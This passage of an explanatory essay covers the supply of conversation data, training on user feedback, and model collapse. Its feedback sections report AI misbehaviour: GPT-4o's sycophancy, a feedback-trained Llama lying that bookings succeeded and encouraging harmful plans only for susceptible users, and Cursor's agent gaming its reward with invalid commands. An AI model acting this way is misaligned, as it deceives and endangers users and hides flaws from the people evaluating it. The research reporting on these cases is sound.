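Villalobos and colleagues also doubt that developers will ever use most of this text. The people who wrote these messages didn't expect anyone to train AI on them, and the researchers call such training a grave violation of privacy that would probably face legal challenges. The text is also split among competing companies, and much of it is probably of low quality. The token count includes messages such as "ok, see you at six", which are of little use for training a model.

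### A year of ChatGPT

Conversations with AI avoid some of these problems, since the developer already holds the text and people often write out a whole problem. In July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, as Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) of OpenAI and two universities report in *How People Use ChatGPT*. If the average message is 50 tokens long, or about 40 words, the yearly flow is

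$$18\ \text{billion} \times 52 \times 50 \approx 47\ \text{trillion tokens}.$$

The message count is reliable, but the average of 50 tokens per message is an assumption. An average of 20 would give 19 trillion tokens a year, and an average of 200, which is possible if many people paste in documents, would give 187 trillion. The count also excludes ChatGPT's business customers and every other company's assistant. Daily messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later, so the total today may well be larger.

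Even so, 47 trillion tokens is more than Qwen3's training set, and commissioning that much text would be very expensive. In a footnote, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words a year, and that their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. On the assumption above, ChatGPT's users write about half as much without being paid.

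These figures leave out the model's replies, which make up most of a conversation. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024. Dividing this by the 451 million daily ChatGPT messages in June of that year gives about 220 generated words per message. This is probably an overestimate because OpenAI's models also write for customers outside ChatGPT, but it suggests that people write only around 15% of the words in a chat log and the rest are synthetic.

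The human part is also less varied than its size suggests. Chatterji and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort a sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic, and found that nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, seeking information or writing. They describe information-seeking as a very close substitute for web search. Developers can learn from these questions what people want to know, but rarely the answers. About two-thirds of the writing requests ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user provides. Some of that text will be original and unavailable elsewhere, and some will come from the web or another AI model.

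Only 4.2% of messages concern computer programming. At average length, they would total about 2 trillion tokens a year, though messages containing code are probably longer than most. About 10% ask for tutoring or teaching. These may be especially informative about what people misunderstand, but they seldom contain expert knowledge.

Suppose that opt-outs and deletions remove a fifth of the 47 trillion tokens and near-duplicates remove half of the rest, leaving about 19 trillion. If 10% to 40% of this is good enough to train on, as with web text, the developer gains between 2 trillion and 7.5 trillion tokens a year. The first two deductions are guesses, but they show how a flow larger than any disclosed training set could shrink to between 5% and 21% of a disclosed set of 36 trillion tokens. Adding that much to the set would lower the data term in the refitted Chinchilla formula by less than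 0.002.

Even without these deductions, messages to AI would only slightly delay the point at which human data runs out. If datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, adding one year of messages, or 47 trillion tokens, to a stock of 300 trillion would make it last about two months longer. Adding five years of messages at the same rate would make it last about eight months longer.

The volume of conversations is therefore a poor reason to expect them to carry AI past human ability. The founder of x.ai gave a better reason, which is that conversations record how people respond to an agent's proposals. Villalobos and colleagues think that, in the long term, models will probably need to learn from interacting with the real world to surpass human knowledge of it. They count users' messages as one possible form of this interaction, alongside experiments and sensory observation.

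### Permission, privacy and copyright

A developer may train on only some of the conversations it holds. OpenAI lets people opt out of having their messages used to train its models, and Chatterji and colleagues excluded those who had opted out from their sample, along with deleted conversations and users who gave their age as under 18. They don't report how many people opt out, but who opts out matters more than how many do. If lawyers, doctors and engineers are more likely to opt out because their work is confidential, the developer loses the conversations that are hardest to replace.

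Training on private text also carries a technical risk, because models can memorise parts of their training data. Researchers have recovered training examples from a model's outputs, including some that contained personal information. Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, so removing duplicates reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. A rare medical question may identify someone even without a name. To protect privacy, a developer has to remove details, but in specialised conversations these are often what make the text useful.

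Copyright could also reduce the usable public stock. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens is adjusted for quality but still includes text that courts or copyright holders may forbid developers to use. If developers had to give up half of it, demand growing 2.4 times a year would reach the limit only about nine or ten months sooner, but the lost half might include much of the best-edited writing. Villalobos and colleagues also see strong arguments for paying the people whose work developers use, which would make some of the text more expensive but keep it available.

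Outsiders can seldom check what data developers have taken. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation for 41 model releases, all with publicly available weights. The documentation disclosed the size of the pretraining data for 37 releases, but only three met the standard for describing its subject matter and only two met the standard for describing its languages. Releases often became less open over time. For example, Llama 2's documentation met a standard for disclosing the use of user data in training, but Llama 3.1's did not. The later documentation was insufficient, but that doesn't show that Meta trained on more user data or less. For most models, only the developer knows how much conversation data ends up in the training set.

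## What has training on users' interactions gained, and what has it spoiled?

Most developers say little about how they train on their customers' data, but a few have described it in detail. Cursor, which makes a programming editor with built-in AI, retrains its models on programmers' reactions to the models' output. Meta has done something similar with social chatbots, and academic researchers have experimented with public collections of conversations. This training has led users to accept the models' output more often, complain less and chat for longer. There is much less evidence that it has enabled models to solve harder problems, and in one well-known case it helped make ChatGPT worse.

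### How a reaction becomes a training target

The simplest signal is a rating, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that marks one answer as good or bad. The developer can use ratings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers in reinforcement learning. The developer can also use Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains the model directly on separate good and bad examples. Many other methods need a judgement of which of two answers to the same request is better, and users rarely supply such comparisons.

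A user's edit to the model's output is more informative, and the developer can train the model to prefer the user's version to its own. Cursor also measures how many of its agent's edits stay in a programmer's code, so it can detect edits that were accepted and later deleted.

Retries are vaguer. Someone who asks for a second answer may dislike the first, or may simply want to see another.

Follow-up complaints are common and often specific. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages refined an earlier request or commented on what was wrong with the answer. Another 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and only about 1% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were refinements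 or complaints.

To train on a complaint, Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its answer in the light of what the user said. The rewrite $y^+$ and the original answer $y^-$ then form a pair. Training on the pair raises the value of

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

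Here $x$ is the conversation before the answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the current model assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability a frozen copy of the model assigns to it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the model learns the preference. The value rises as the rewrite becomes more likely relative to the original. This method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), teaches the model to immediately give the answer that the user had to ask for twice.

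Even with accepted code, which looks like the cleanest signal, somebody has to decide what counts as a rejection. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open imitation of Cursor's method, pressing the Tab key counts as acceptance, and typing something else or doing nothing for ten seconds counts as rejection. The software therefore records a rejection even if the programmer has only stopped to answer the phone.

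Complaints need even more interpretation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled every user turn in about a hundred conversations and then asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. Even with their improved prompt, the model found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Microsoft had more success with overall satisfaction. *Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)* describes a system that collects how users express satisfaction or frustration, condenses this into a scoring guide and has GPT-4 apply the guide to whole conversations. The researchers tested it on conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. By Microsoft's own measurement, it scored 77.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the users (the weighted F1-score), while GPT-4 without the guide scored 74.1. An open-source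 reward model, trained on the preferences of people outside the conversation, scored 17.8. Outsiders' preferences seem to be a poor predictor of whether the user was satisfied. Microsoft says that its systems continuously learn from interactions, but these results are about measuring satisfaction and include no gain from training on it.

### Programmers who accept or reject

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

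$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by making no suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on whether the model could make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

To raise the average reward $J$, Cursor uses the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)\right].$$

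The state $s$ is the programmer's code, the action $a$ is to show a suggestion or show nothing, and $R$ is the reward. Each update makes rewarded actions more likely in similar states and penalised ones less likely. The formula holds only if the actions come from the version of the model being trained, so logs from earlier versions are of limited use. Cursor releases a new version, collects users' reactions and updates the model again every 1.5 to 2 hours.

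According to Cursor, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new model would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and they would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. That would make the editor more pleasant to use, but the improvement would come from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and it doesn't separate the effect of the new training from any other changes to the model.

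GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* explains that rejections matter because training on examples of good edits cannot explicitly teach a model what makes an edit bad. GitHub added reinforcement learning with an automated grader to teach this. For a separate code-completion model, GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate, again by the company's own count. This looks more like a gain in useful output than Cursor's result does. But the new model also produces text three times as fast, which may lead people to accept more of it, and the post credits developer feedback only in general terms.

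By March 2026, Cursor had applied the same idea to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company gathers billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. They argue that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, so real use supplies human reactions that artificial training environments lack.

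Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. If 10 in 100 answers had drawn a complaint before, about 9.7 would afterwards, and the shorter wait may account for some of that drop. Gains of this size are useful at Cursor's scale, and the company can repeat the cycle several times a day, but it hasn't published a series of results that would show whether the gains add up.

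### Learning from complaints

Jin and colleagues ran one of the more informative experiments on ordinary conversation, because they also trained models without the users' feedback. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and the users' side of the WildChat conversations. One version learned from answers rewritten to take account of the user's complaint. Its control learned from answers that the model had regenerated without access to the complaint or its first attempt. A third version learned from a reward model that scored 64 candidate answers using a profile of the user drawn from their earlier conversations. Its control used a reward model without the profile.

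For the test on real users' requests, an OpenAI model compared each version's answers with ChatGPT's original answers on held-out conversations from 100 people. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are standard tests of how well a model follows instructions, and they also use a model as the judge. The AlpacaEval scores below are corrected for answer length.

| Training | Real users' requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
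|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without a profile | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with a profile | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

The version trained on complaints gained 19.5 points on the users' requests, but the control gained 13.8. On the standard tests, the complaints added only 0.5 and 1.2 points, and user profiles made a similarly small difference. Both kinds of user information helped more with personalisation, which means giving each person the kind of answer they like. Ten human judges preferred the two versions trained with user information to the original Llama in 73% and 74% of comparisons, but the judges don't appear to have compared these versions with the controls.

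Most of the gains depended on careful filtering. When Jin and colleagues trained on the rewrites without it, the gains fell from 23.4 to 2.5 points on users' requests and from 17.7 to 3.3 on the standard tests. The filter relied on a reward model, so the users' complaints were of little use without another source of judgement to sort them. Variety also helped, as training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten.

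Liu and colleagues got weaker results. They took 20,000 conversations at a time from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection in which people mostly test models. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests that had led to complaints, given either the request and the complaint or the request alone. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. MT-Bench tests models on 80 short questions that people wrote for it, and WildBench tests them on longer, harder requests from real users.

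| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, without → with complaint | WildBench, without → with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

The complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on the easy test and hurt in all four on the hard one. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear and detailed instructions less closely. Imitating GPT-4o-mini had a much larger effect than the complaints did. Training Mistral on GPT-4o-mini's new answers to randomly chosen WildChat requests, without using any complaints, raised its WildBench score from −19 to 56.

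Praise was also an unreliable sign of a good answer. In both collections, the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. Reading them, Liu and colleagues found people congratulating the model for agreeing to an improper request, often after a "jailbreak", an attempt to get round its safety training. A developer who simply rewards praised answers would reward some of these improper ones too.

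In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such results underrate feedback because the automated judges are biased against it. They inserted errors into good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and asked two models to improve the altered answers with and without simulated feedback. They also tested real complaints from public conversations.

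| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

They then looked at the real complaints that a model had resolved only with feedback. A strong language model, asked to choose between the revisions made with and without feedback, preferred the successful revision in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. In another test, on inserted errors, the large model was also worse at judging the problems it couldn't fix alone. This is probably the best argument for users' feedback as a source of new ability, because users seem to provide information where the models' own judgement is weak.

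The results on inserted errors are fairly convincing, although the simulated user always knew what was wrong. The results on real complaints are less secure. A revision counted as a success if it addressed the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint, and the complaint itself may be mistaken. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked the automated verdicts by hand, Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) was only 0.24 on the real data, compared with 0.81 on inserted errors. They also tested only revisions and trained no model on them. Liu and colleagues may have underestimated what complaints contain, but a model that can use a complaint to revise a response won't necessarily become more capable by training on thousands of them.

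More than half of the real complaints were no use for this purpose. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out the ones that should change the answer for everybody who asks the same question, and it kept 48%. The rest included cases like a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, learning from such a complaint is within-user learning, which doesn't improve the model for other people.

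### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a rare published account of an interaction loop that ran for many rounds. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025.

After each release, the team filtered the logs for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and selected a varied sample. Paid annotators, rather than users, supplied most of the judgement by comparing possible replies, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. Candidate models then generated several replies to each real user's message, and the team used the reward model to pick the best. The next version was trained on those replies before a final stage of reinforcement learning.

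The team tested five direct signals from users, including "love" reactions and written feedback. It ended up using only two, the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing the conversation within ten minutes. These served only to select training examples. Nie and colleagues found the signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and they say how to use them effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

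Each release went through a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. "Breadth" measures how regularly people used the characters, and "depth" measures how much, counting only people who used them at all. By Meta's own figures, seven of the eight releases improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12, which left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. The reward model had rated its replies higher than the previous version's for 70.7% of users' messages, but for only 43.7% of internal ones. Version 12 had learned to write replies that scored well but that people didn't like. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%.

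The account is good evidence that a developer can repeat the loop and keep finding improvements. But Meta didn't run a parallel series without users' data, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from that data, and Nie and colleagues say that the overall growth in engagement didn't come entirely from the models. They were also aiming for engagement rather than record scores on standard tests, and mixed in the original Llama training data to keep those scores competitive. The characters did become much better at following instructions (their score rose from 59.2% to 84.8%), probably in large part because of annotators whose job was to try to make characters depart from their descriptions.

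### When approval becomes the goal

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed, so the ratings alone may not explain the problem. A few days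 earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's safeguards also failed to stop the update. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, people who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings among other measures, so the company was partly checking the model against the same kind of approval it had trained the model to win. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

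An earlier experiment produced much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell customers that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage simulated users who wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use or violence.

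Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Its average scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. A developer could miss the problem, because a harm that affects one user in fifty can easily disappear in an average.

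The remedies were only partly effective. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying to talking customers out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. It does show what training can do if such people exist. Similar effects appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

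Milder forms of this have since appeared in a commercial product. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the reward.

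Jackson and colleagues are fairly relaxed about this. They argue that people trying to get work done are harder to satisfy than a benchmark, so each trick soon shows up as a fault that the company can fix. That is plausible for an agent that stops editing files, since programmers will notice, but much less reassuring for flattery, because the people being flattered may give the best ratings.

### Better fit or new ability?

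Nearly all the measured gains are improvements in fit, meaning that the model does more of what its users want with abilities it may already have had. Tab improved mainly by showing fewer unwanted suggestions, Meta's characters became more engaging, and the complaints in Jin and colleagues' experiment helped mostly with individual tastes. Repeated gains in fit wouldn't lead to superintelligence, but they have practical value, and fit isn't completely separate from ability, because a model that misinterprets half its instructions can't use the rest of what it has learned.

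Jin and colleagues report one result that looks more like new ability. They trained Llama on mathematical solutions that contained errors, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and had the model rewrite the solutions. Its average score on four tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning rose from 26.5 to 31.8. The gain extended beyond mathematics, even though the comments never gave the right answer. However, the "users" were simulated, and their comments came from a dataset in which human annotators had already marked every step as right or wrong, so they were more reliable than real users, who are seldom so accurate. The experiment also lacked a control in which the model rewrote its solutions without the comments, and in the conversation experiment that kind of control produced most of the gain.

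Cursor's later work suggests that developers turn to synthetic tasks, rather than user interactions, when they want a model to handle harder problems. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, mainly to give it more difficult work. With synthetic tasks, a developer can set the difficulty instead of relying on whatever tasks users bring.

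The public experiments may understate what this training can achieve, since most used small or old models and reactions that arrived within minutes. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between conversations with their users. Feedback would be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work instead of a single edit. A program that still runs correctly after a month of use is better evidence of good work than a thumbs-up, and training on that result could give a model information that neither it nor the user had when the work began. Cursor says it is adapting its training to these longer tasks but has not yet reported any results.

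## Do models get worse when they are trained on what models wrote?

They can, and in the worst case each new model is worse than the last until the outputs are nonsense. Researchers call this model collapse. It matters for the data flywheel because a developer who trains on whole conversations trains mostly on a model's output. Developers can also train on model output by accident when they collect web pages that models wrote.

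Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this worry famous with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases in its training data, from late collapse, in which its outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary much less. Both develop from the errors that any model makes when it learns from a limited sample.

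### How the errors build up

The simplest case needs no neural network. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. Then draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those, and repeat. The sample's own average always sits a little closer to the sampled numbers than the true average does, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small. On average,

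$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2_{k+1}\right] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)\sigma^2_k.$$

A loss of 1% a round hardly matters once, but after 100 rounds the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37% of the original.

Most sequences lose more variance than the average, because chance errors multiply from round to round and a few sequences that keep most of their variance pull the average up. The median sequence has only about 13% of its variance left after 100 rounds. By then, the centre of the curve has also moved, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

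Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the median variance still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 if the rounds go on indefinitely. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single sequence is what matters in practice, because developers of large models can't afford to train many sequences and average the results.

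Larger samples slow the process down a lot. With 10,000 numbers a round, the expected variance would still be about 99% of the original after 100 rounds.

Large samples give less protection to rare cases. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and each model learns from 1,000 sentences that the previous model wrote. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model will not learn about the disease, and neither will its successors. A sample of a million sentences would almost certainly include the disease, but something that appears in only one sentence in a million would still have about a 37% chance of being left out.

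If text is sampled exactly according to a model's probabilities, a rare case's share of the text is as likely to rise as to fall, and the case dies out because it can't recover once its share reaches zero. Developers usually don't sample this way, and often make a model favour its more probable outputs because these tend to read better. A rare case then appears less often in the generated text than in the data the model was trained on, and the next model learns a lower frequency for it.

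Shumailov and colleagues describe two further sources of error. A model may be too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. The training procedure may also be biased in ways that unlimited data wouldn't correct. Each new model learns from data that already contains its predecessors' errors and has no way to distinguish them from facts.

### Nine generations of a small language model

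For their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The resulting model continued each 64-token block of the training set with another 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on this dataset and repeated the process for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

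The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Lower is better. On real Wikipedia text, the original OPT-125m scored 115, and training on wikitext2 brought this down to 34. When models were then trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, it rose only slightly, and the scale on the article's chart for that experiment stops at 42.

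The later models got worse, but they remained far better at the task than the model that had not been trained on wikitext2. The sample outputs look much worse than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about revival architecture, with some muddled dates. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Later models lost rare cases, mostly writing text that the first model would have been very likely to produce. They also accumulated errors, writing some text that the first model would almost never have produced. When the researchers penalised the models for repeating themselves, perplexity doubled, so repetition wasn't the cause.

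Neither the experiment nor the mathematics shows that developers are on course for collapse. In both, each model learns mostly or entirely from the previous model's output, while a real developer can keep its original training data. Gizmodo said that models could turn original content into "irredeemable gibberish" within a few generations. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* was more careful, explaining that the models wouldn't simply stop working.

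### Throwing the old data away, or keeping it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, examined what happens when developers keep the original data. Their mathematical model is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. It learns the weights from $T$ examples whose answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The fitted model then generates new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those.

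If the new answers replace the old ones, the expected error after $n$ rounds is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n.$$

If every generation's answers stay in the training set alongside the original data, it is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) \le \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

The factor $\pi^2/6$ is about 1.64, so the error never exceeds the first model's by more than 64%, however many rounds follow.

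When each generation's answers are added to the earlier data, the error stays bounded because each new generation supplies a smaller share of the training set. The second generation supplies half of the data and the tenth supplies a tenth. The noise in generation $i$ therefore shifts the weights by only $1/i$ of the amount it would if the model were trained on that generation alone. The error depends on the square of that shift, so each generation adds an amount proportional to $1/i^2$, and the sum of these amounts is finite. If each generation's answers replace the earlier data instead, they make up the whole training set, and their noise adds its full amount to the error permanently.

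Generating more text each time doesn't stop the error from growing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a developer who discards the old data but draws a larger synthetic dataset each round to match the size of the accumulated one. The contributions to the error then shrink only as $1/i$, and their sum keeps growing, though very slowly. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's.

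| Rounds | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on TinyStories, a set of children's stories. With replacement, the average next-token penalty of a nine-million-parameter GPT-2 model rose from 1.82 to 2.39 by the fourth round and to 2.91 by the tenth, which roughly triples its perplexity. By the eighth round, a larger model was inventing words such as "possibilitant". With accumulation, the small model's penalty had fallen slightly by the fourth round, to 1.74. Replacement did much more damage when the researchers restricted the small model's sampling to keep it close to its most probable words, raising the penalty to 9.85 by the tenth round.

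GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was also synthetic. Training once on a stronger model's text did no evident harm. The harm came from repeatedly training models on earlier models' output without returning to the original stories.

Accumulation was less successful with images. In a sequence of models that generated faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses appeared less often. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues had concluded from an earlier experiment that keeping a fixed set of real data only delays the decline, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same chart as showing that the error levels off. Their own proof supports this reading, at least for simple models. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) cites later work in which Apratim Dey and David Donoho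 claim the same $\pi^2/6$ bound for a much wider class of models.

Accumulation avoids collapse, which makes synthetic data fairly safe, but in the regression model every later generation is still worse than the first. A developer who kept reusing only the original data would have a lower error than one who accumulated synthetic answers. Ten times as much human data would cut the error to about a tenth. The synthetic answers don't help in this model because they contain no information that the original data lacked. To be useful, they would need to be better than random draws from the model that generated them, for example because someone had filtered or checked them.

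Developers also cannot keep adding to their old data forever, because each model would cost more to train than the last. Vu and colleagues think that developers in practice draw a limited sample from the old and new data together. Suppose the training set has a fixed size, a share $a$ of it comes from the previous model, and the rest is fresh human data. In the regression setting, the error then settles at roughly $1/(1-a^2)$ times what it would be with human data alone. This multiplier is 1.3 when half the data is synthetic, but rises to 5 at 90% and 50 at 99%.

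### Can a small share do harm?

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. It reports that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, larger and larger training sets can stop improving the model. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the same work but gives the figure as 0.1%.

They also study regression, but the synthetic examples follow a fixed rule that differs from the true one. If a share $p$ of the data follows the wrong rule, a model with unlimited data learns a blend that lies a fraction $p$ of the way from the true rule to the wrong one. The error is again squared, so the part that no amount of data can remove is about

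$$\zeta \approx p^2 D,$$

where $D$ is the error of a model that has learned the wrong rule perfectly. There is no safe threshold in this formula, and the difference between 1% and 0.1% is only one of degree. But a 1% share leaves an error of one ten-thousandth of $D$. A 10% share leaves a hundredth, and a 50% share a quarter.

"Collapse" is a strong word for an error floor that may be tiny. The two results are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it can still fall towards zero. The first question matters more to a developer who only wants the next model to be no worse than the last. The second matters more to anyone hoping to reach superintelligence by adding data, since even a low floor eventually stops progress from that source.

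How much it matters depends on $D$, the quality of the synthetic data. The analysis assumes that this quality stays the same as models improve, but a better model would presumably write better text. It also assumes that training treats all examples alike. Dohmatob and colleagues show that giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the floor unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero, but they leave the question of filtering out bad examples largely to others.

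Dohmatob and colleagues also find that larger models generally suffer more when the synthetic data is poor. This pattern can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples. Today's large language models tend to have too few parameters relative to their training data for that to happen, if the comparison applies to them at all. Even Kimi K2 has about 15 times as many training tokens as parameters. The researchers report that experiments with image classifiers and GPT-2 models support the theory, but those models are far smaller than any a laboratory would now release.

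### One name for several things

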